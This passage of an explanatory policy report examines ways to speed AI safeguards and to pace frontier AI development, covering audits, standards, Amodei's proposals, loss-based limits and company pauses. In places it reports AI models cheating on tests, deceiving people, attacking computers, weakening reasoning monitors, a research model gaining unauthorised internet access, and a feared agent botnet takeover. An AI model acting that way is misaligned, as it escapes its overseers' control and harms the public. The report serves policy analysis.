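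An expiration date in a law can also force a review. Under the June draft, the override of state laws would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it. The official summary of the FRONTIER Act doesn't mention an expiration date.

### Licensed private auditors

Governments can license private organisations to check AI companies instead of hiring every inspector themselves. These organisations can work in parallel, like the three teams in the backlog model, and can pay higher salaries than most public agencies.

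According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers. New York had passed a similar requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations strongly influenced by industry (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, called the bill's audits "all liability and no standards" (Gadget Review, *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*).

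The trade group has a point, because an Illinois auditor will check whether a company follows its own framework, not whether the framework is any good, and the state has no licensing system for auditors. But requiring audits could also create demand for standards, because auditors will need methods they can defend in court.

The FRONTIER Act would go further and require large developers to have a yearly compliance audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also need a licensed organisation to judge continuously whether their safeguards were adequate. If that organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, and the developer could challenge either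 in court. Like the White House Accord, the bill would cover models that a company never meant to sell.

The bill would give the government 180 days to write the licensing rules. Europe's standards bodies missed a much longer deadline, so the government may miss this one too. Auditors would also find it extremely hard to judge whether safeguards are adequate, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest auditors with different guesses about the chance of a disaster could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

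Such a system has already failed for medical devices. The German company TÜV Rheinland, which European authorities had approved to certify devices, certified the quality system of the French implant maker PIP while PIP was filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and hiding this from inspectors. An AI auditor who reads a company's records without testing its models could make the same mistake. The FRONTIER Act would give auditors access to unredacted records at any time and require a federal watchdog to report yearly on their independence, but developers would still choose and pay their auditors.

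### The case for private standards

Mueller and Yoo would let private bodies set most of the rules. Companies, researchers and civil society groups would agree on voluntary standards, while the government would punish companies that falsely claimed to follow them and stop large firms from abusing the process. They call this a "second-best" approach and compare it with regulation as it works in practice, not with an ideal system.

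Some argue that developers notice changes long before officials do. The EU's first draft of the AI Act assumed that each AI system had a specific purpose, and lawmakers had to rework it after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Regulators also struggle to hire experts when new AI PhDs can earn as much as $800,000 in industry.

Competition can improve private standards as well. When Tim Berners-Lee and other web developers grew tired of slow debates at one standards body in the 1990s, they founded another, the World Wide Web Consortium. A mandatory government standard is harder to escape if it turns out badly. Companies in different countries can also adopt a voluntary standard without a treaty.

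But companies have little commercial reason to adopt some of the most important standards. A standard that lets two products work together can increase sales, whereas a test for bias costs money and may reveal something embarrassing. Mueller and Yoo reply that companies will adopt demanding standards to avoid lawsuits, public anger and stricter laws. But the threat of stricter laws is weak while Congress is deadlocked, and the public has to learn of a problem before it can get angry about it.

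Another objection is that the committees make political choices although nobody elected them, and large companies can outnumber charities on them. In an example from Mueller and Yoo, civil society groups make up 15% of a committee and most of them object to a decision. The committee can still declare consensus if nearly everyone else agrees and has tried to resolve the objections.

They suggest requiring consensus within each group instead. This would protect the minority but give each group something close to a veto, and it could use up the time that private standards are supposed to save. They add that companies influence governments too, citing a finding that industry groups had 170 times as many informal contacts with the US Environmental Protection Agency as public interest groups had. This is a fair warning against idealising regulation, but voters can replace legislators who give in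 to lobbyists, which they can't do with members of a standards committee.

Private committees can also be slow. CEN and CENELEC, which are private bodies, resorted to a fast track because their normal process was too slow.

A government can give a private standard force without writing it into general law. Wasi and colleagues describe how the United States did this with software bills of materials, which list the components in a program. An executive order and later purchasing rules required companies to provide these lists if they wanted to sell to the government. The same method could spread a test for AI systems quickly, although it would have less effect on developers that don't need government customers.

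### What the internet's protocols show

The internet is the best historical argument for building first and standardising later. In the late 1970s ISO began work on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a complete plan for how computers should communicate. Many governments backed it. ISO's committees designed most of the system in advance, and Mueller and Yoo conclude that the result was far too complex to be practical.

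Its rival, TCP/IP, is a pair of protocols that split data into packets and carry them between networks. Engineers improved it on networks that people were already using. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which took over much of this work in 1986, described its method as "rough consensus and running code." Its members wanted a working version before they approved a standard. TCP/IP won, even though the US government began requiring its agencies to buy OSI products in 1990.

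The US Defense Department paid for the development of TCP/IP and ordered its own network to adopt it in 1983. This funding and early mandate helped a flexible process succeed, so the outcome was not simply a victory for private standards over public ones.

Network engineers also had two advantages that people writing AI safety standards lack. First, they could test a protocol thousands of times a day and see at once whether a message had arrived. Nobody can run a real biological attack to check whether a standard on biological weapons works. Second, anyone who ignored the winning protocol couldn't reach everyone else, while an AI developer can ignore a safety standard and still sell its model.

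Early internet engineers concentrated on making communication possible and left much of the security for later, and their successors are still fixing it. AI committees can copy the engineers' habit of trying out a standard before approving it, in this case on real models, but they should be more cautious about putting off security.

### Comparing the time saved

| Instrument | Speed | Binding force | Who writes the rule | Main weakness |
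|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Just over nine months | Voluntary, but supports legal duties | Independent experts | Companies set their own acceptable risk |
| NIST zero drafts | Might save several months of drafting | None by themselves | NIST, then a private committee | The committee can start the argument again |
| Disclosure laws | Three months from signature to force in California, a year in New York | Binding | Legislators set the duty and companies write the details | Companies can weaken their promises |
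| Regulatory sandboxes | Trials can start before permanent rules exist | Temporary terms set by the regulator | Regulator, with participating companies | Rare disasters are unlikely to appear |
| Scheduled reviews | Often yearly | Depends on whether the reviewer can change the rule | Officials or legislators | Nobody may act on the findings |
| Licensed auditors | 180 days for licensing rules under the FRONTIER Act | Binding if a law requires them | Government licenses auditors, who apply the rules | No agreed pass mark |
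| Private consensus standards | Months to years | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires them | Mostly company experts | Little reason to adopt costly safeguards |

The code and zero drafts mainly speed up drafting, while disclosure laws leave legislators with much less to draft. Sandboxes produce evidence earlier, and reviews require someone to look for outdated rules. Auditors can shorten the queue for inspections. Private standards can help when companies notice a problem before officials do, but competitors and critics still need time to agree.

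None of these instruments guarantees enforcement, as New York's hiring law showed. Writing rules faster can also make them harder to apply. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) points to collections of more than 1,400 AI-related standards and over 200 American laws and regulations, and warns that companies don't know which ones to follow.

The lack of reliable tests is harder to fix. Suppose six of the 12 months each safeguard takes in the backlog model are spent finding a test that works. If better procedures halved the other six, each safeguard would still take nine months, and the two-year backlog would fall only from 4 to about 3.3. Faster procedures also can't make a test reliable once a model has learned to cheat on it. A licensed auditor with METR's data on GPT-5.6 Sol would have had no better way than METR did to choose between the conflicting estimates.

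## Slowing AI development so that safeguards can catch up

If nobody can find working tests sooner, the other way to narrow the gap is to slow the arrival of new models. Campaigners have asked AI companies to do this since 2023, and in the second half of 2026 two leading companies began doing so for weeks at a time.

### From a pause to pacing

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, wanted the labs to spend the time writing shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk. No leading developer paused, and no government imposed a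 moratorium. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, that July.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the letter's proposal made little sense in 2023. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from the extra months. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair objection to the letter's timing, but it applies only to research. Companies could have agreed in 2023 on how outsiders should audit them, and they were still working that out three years later.

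In 2026, people inside AI companies began calling for a slowdown. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in June that two senior Anthropic staff, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, wanted a globally coordinated agreement to temporarily pause frontier development, or at least slow it. Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing days earlier, and Scientific American noted that sceptics read such warnings as business strategy. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026).

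### Why Amodei changed his mind

In an essay published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI models were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement (RSI). The second was the Hugging Face breach. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months, a group of agents with similar motives but greater abilities might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

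He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company hosts embedded evaluators, who can check whether it keeps any promise to slow down.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

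The second step needs government help partly because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk responded favourably to the idea. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed and that Washington dismissed the idea as a hoax.

Amodei argues that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, provided developers use the time to make models safer. This assumes that alignment, the work of making models behave as people intend, is close enough to a solution for two years to make a large difference. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) agrees that AI is moving too fast but thinks solving alignment will take many years.

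### Five principles for a law

On 30 November, in the sequel to his essay, Amodei outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. It has five parts:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed organisations test the models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use.
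3. Embedded evaluators get roughly the same access as employees.
4. A speed limit prevents full RSI.
5. Capability thresholds block models whose safety and security have not improved to match.

The first two also cover training and internal use, whereas the testing system he proposed in June concentrated on releases.

Amodei also wants the federal law to set minimum requirements that states can exceed in most areas, and he would leave companies liable for harm even if they complied with it. His position conflicts with the part of the FRONTIER Act that would override the main state laws on frontier AI. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with him on both points, although he criticises much else in the plan.

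### A waiting period for AI that builds AI

AI companies have used models for years to filter training data and make chips run more efficiently, and this doesn't alarm Amodei. He uses "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) to mean a model that builds its successor, which builds its own successor, with no human intervention or understanding. AI can't do this yet, but he thinks it may be able to soon. Anyone setting a speed limit therefore has to choose a threshold somewhere between these existing uses and full RSI.

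Under his proposal, for the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could extend this period substantially. The rule would not stop customers from using the model in the meantime.

Somebody would have to measure whether a new model is "significantly" more capable, which requires an agreed score and margin. Somebody would also have to monitor how the company uses the model. Embedded evaluators are the obvious candidates, because they could read the internal logs that show which teams and programs use it. An inspector who visited twice a year would be unlikely to notice a violation.

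A company could evade the rule by releasing many small improvements. If the wait applied only to models that scored at least 10 points higher than the last, a company that improved its model by nine points at a time would never have to wait. It could also classify capability research as safety research. Teaching a model to find faults in software, for example, improves security and also makes the model a better programmer. Or it could train an older model on the new one's answers and use the older model instead. Even an honest company could spend the 90 days preparing experiments and run them all on day 91.

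Estimates of how much time the rule would gain vary widely. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that six more generations of models remain before humans lose the ability to stop AI. On that assumption, a 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment, would gain 84 days. A wait of 60 to 90 days would gain 12 to 18 months, which is close to the extra year or two Amodei wants.

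Lifland's forecasting model gives much smaller figures. It predicts that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. For a 14-day wait, the delays are about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and the figures for the longer wait rest on the generous assumption that it applies to every small improvement. The two estimates probably differ because research continues during a wait. Staff still have their older models, so a 90-day wait sets a company back by much less than 90 days of progress.

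### Limits based on capability

The fifth principle resembles the companies' own frontier safety frameworks, except that the government would enforce it. It needs a measure of capability that applies to every developer and won't saturate as quickly as FrontierMath's hardest level did.

OpenAI's chief scientist suggested one on 22 November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed using pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Its loss shows how badly it predicts text it has not seen before:

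Loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here n is the number of tokens in the text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so log-perplexity is another name for the loss. A loss of 0.7 gives a perplexity of about 2, which is the same uncertainty as choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

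Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to set common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stop at each one until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought.

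The companies may not have long to agree. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the 13 OpenAI models for which Pachocki published figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI's models would take 11 months to cross the window from 0.70 to 0.68 at the earlier rate, but less than seven weeks at the later rate. The later rate covers less than a year and may depend on only a few models, so it could easily change.

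One advantage of loss as a measure is that it has remained informative while many benchmarks became obsolete, as Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, says researchers can also use it to forecast how strong a model is after pretraining, so a regulator could get a warning before the developer has finished the model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan also published Anthropic's loss curve, a kind of data that AI companies rarely share.

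But pretraining loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers and actions. Lorica reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would have treated the two models the same. It would also encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. The EU AI Act's compute threshold has the same weakness with inference-time scaling.

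The figures are also hard to compare between companies. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one company's software divides the passage into 120 tokens and the other's into 180, the first model has a loss of 0.75 per token and the second 0.50. Davidmanheim warns in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any fixed limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve that problem. The companies would still need to test their models on the same text, but OpenAI measured its models on its own private code.

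A dishonest developer could make a capable model look weak. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of a model trained never to use the letter "Z", which would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable. Evaluators who could inspect the training data would probably notice this, but a regulator who received only the final perplexity score would not. Larsen and colleagues conclude that a perplexity limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing AI development. They still consider it harder to game than a rule that lets companies proceed once they have written a convincing safety case.

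Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap doesn't require judging whether a model's safeguards match its capabilities, which nobody can yet do reliably. Even so, Lifland supports giving the government the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

### What has actually slowed

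Only OpenAI and Anthropic have described specific delays.

| Company | What it delayed | Length | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Over |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Over |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Continuing |
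| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | Continuing |
| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model | Experimental |

OpenAI announced its August pause, which Axios reported at the time, four weeks after admitting its part in the Hugging Face breach. It paused more broadly in September because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped to make repairs and restarted 11 days later, once they were done. It now runs frontier training without live internet access, has its strongest models continually test the containment, and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

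Anthropic announced a six-week training delay to protect its model weights from theft and improve alignment, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The company says no incident led to the delay, and it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Parekh reports that dozens of technical staff have moved from capability teams to safety and security, and that over 100 more will follow.

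Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's forecast suggests that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The company can make up much of the lost time later because its other research continues.

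Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Investors may have admired the company's caution or concluded that the delay would cost it very little.

### Slowing down while speeding up

The Straits Times's coverage of the announcement also cited METR's finding, published earlier in November, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. The exact ratio, 1.9, measures how fast the models' scores rise on a combined benchmark. It doesn't mean that Anthropic finishes models in half the time or that its staff work twice as fast.

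Amodei had already written in September that RSI was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic, and the 14-day wait is his first attempt to restrain it. But the comparison makes the delays look small. If a company stopped improving its models for six weeks and then resumed at 1.9 times its old rate, it would be back on its old trend less than seven weeks after resuming, and ahead of it from then on.

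### China and the American lead

According to Parekh, Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If American companies alone slowed down, and his plan gained the year or two he hopes for, they could lose their lead and fall as much as 18 months behind.

Lifland and colleagues reply that a slowdown in the United States would slow China as well. Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer new methods to steal. If each month of American delay slowed China by half a month, a two-year slowdown would reduce the American lead by one year instead of two. Amodei also wants tighter export controls on chips, which would give American companies more room to slow down.

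The alternative is an agreement with China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to show that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume research, but only as fast as they needed to in order to stay ahead. So far, the White House has taken steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help in an emergency and might build some trust, but it wouldn't slow AI development.

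*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. It argues that a slightly better model doesn't bring military dominance by itself, because factories, energy and alliances matter too. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh these, Bauschard sees no reason to assume that the country that built it would still control it. The argument is strongest if progress stays gradual, but if recursive self-improvement let a small lead grow quickly, a few months could matter a great deal.

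Any agreement would also be hard to verify. A large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity, which a foreign government might detect. Breaking a ban on using finished models for research would leave much less evidence outside the building. Embedded evaluators could check compliance in California, but China and the United States would each be reluctant to let the other's inspectors into its leading labs. A treaty would therefore probably have to limit something easier to count, such as chips.

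### Who pays for a slowdown

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right about AI, a year's delay would lead to a very large number of deaths. A slowdown also does more harm than holding back a single release, because it postpones every later model too. The proposed waiting period would do less harm than this suggests, since customers could use a new model at once and, on Lifland's estimate, later models would arrive only months late, but such a short delay would also gain little time.

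Karpf, who studies the manifestos of technology executives, objects to who is setting the pace. When Amodei published his first essay, Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to go public. Karpf allows that the concern may be genuine but doubts that the industry should police itself. Amodei gave some support to this criticism when he wrote that coordination would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage."

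Under a common limit, the leading company would have to stop first, while its rivals caught up. But a limit that lasted for years could keep the same few companies at the top, particularly if they helped choose the measure. That is a good reason to give the decision to a public agency.

### Critics who want more

Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's whole strategy. He thinks the practices it wants others to copy in a race to the top are "woefully inadequate", and that the company draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence by competing so hard. Häggström compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he complained that Amodei wanted to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 when he needed to stop the car. Häggström now thinks 85 would have been a more accurate figure than 50.

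Häggström supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do. The writer Scott Alexander has argued against SURA, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, have criticised his argument. The effect of a unilateral stop would depend largely on how others responded. It could achieve more than any waiting period if it shocked governments into acting. But if the company's customers and researchers moved to a competitor, the public would lose one of the more cautious developers and gain very little time.

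Amodei's partial measures avoid that gamble but have the weakness Häggström identifies. Anthropic is unwilling to adopt the 60 to 90 days it recommends for everyone until its competitors have to do the same.

### What the extra time is for

Amodei used to ask supporters of a pause what they would do with the time. He now has an answer, which is that today's models are capable enough to cheat, deceive and attack computers, so researchers can study those behaviours directly and try to train them away. Monitoring is probably the most urgent task, because developers rely heavily on reading a model's reasoning and that method is getting less reliable. Security is nearly as urgent, because someone who steals a company's model weights could keep developing the model while the company slows down.

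Other work would have to happen outside the companies. The introduction to the Institute for Progress's *Should we pace AI self improvement* mentions better security around biological laboratories, which would help even if a model's safeguards failed. Amodei wants time for public debate about how society should use AI. Standards bodies could also use the extra time, although a slowdown of a year or two would be shorter than the 41 months they needed for EN 18286.

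Both halves of the plan matter in the backlog model. With a new capability every four months and 12 months of work on each safeguard, the backlog after two years is 4. It would fall to 2 if waiting periods stretched the four months to six, or if extra staff and better methods halved the work on each safeguard to six months. Doing both would stop the backlog from growing.

A delay can easily pass without achieving any of this. According to Lorica, Kaplan's post warned that companies under a pretraining limit might use the time to find better training methods, then advance faster when the limit ended. The 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause, after which training could have resumed whether or not the safety protocols worked. Pachocki's version lasts until developers reach a milestone, which gives them a commercial reason to do the safety work. Anthropic's delay falls in between, since it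 has a provisional date in January and the company will judge for itself whether it has made enough progress.
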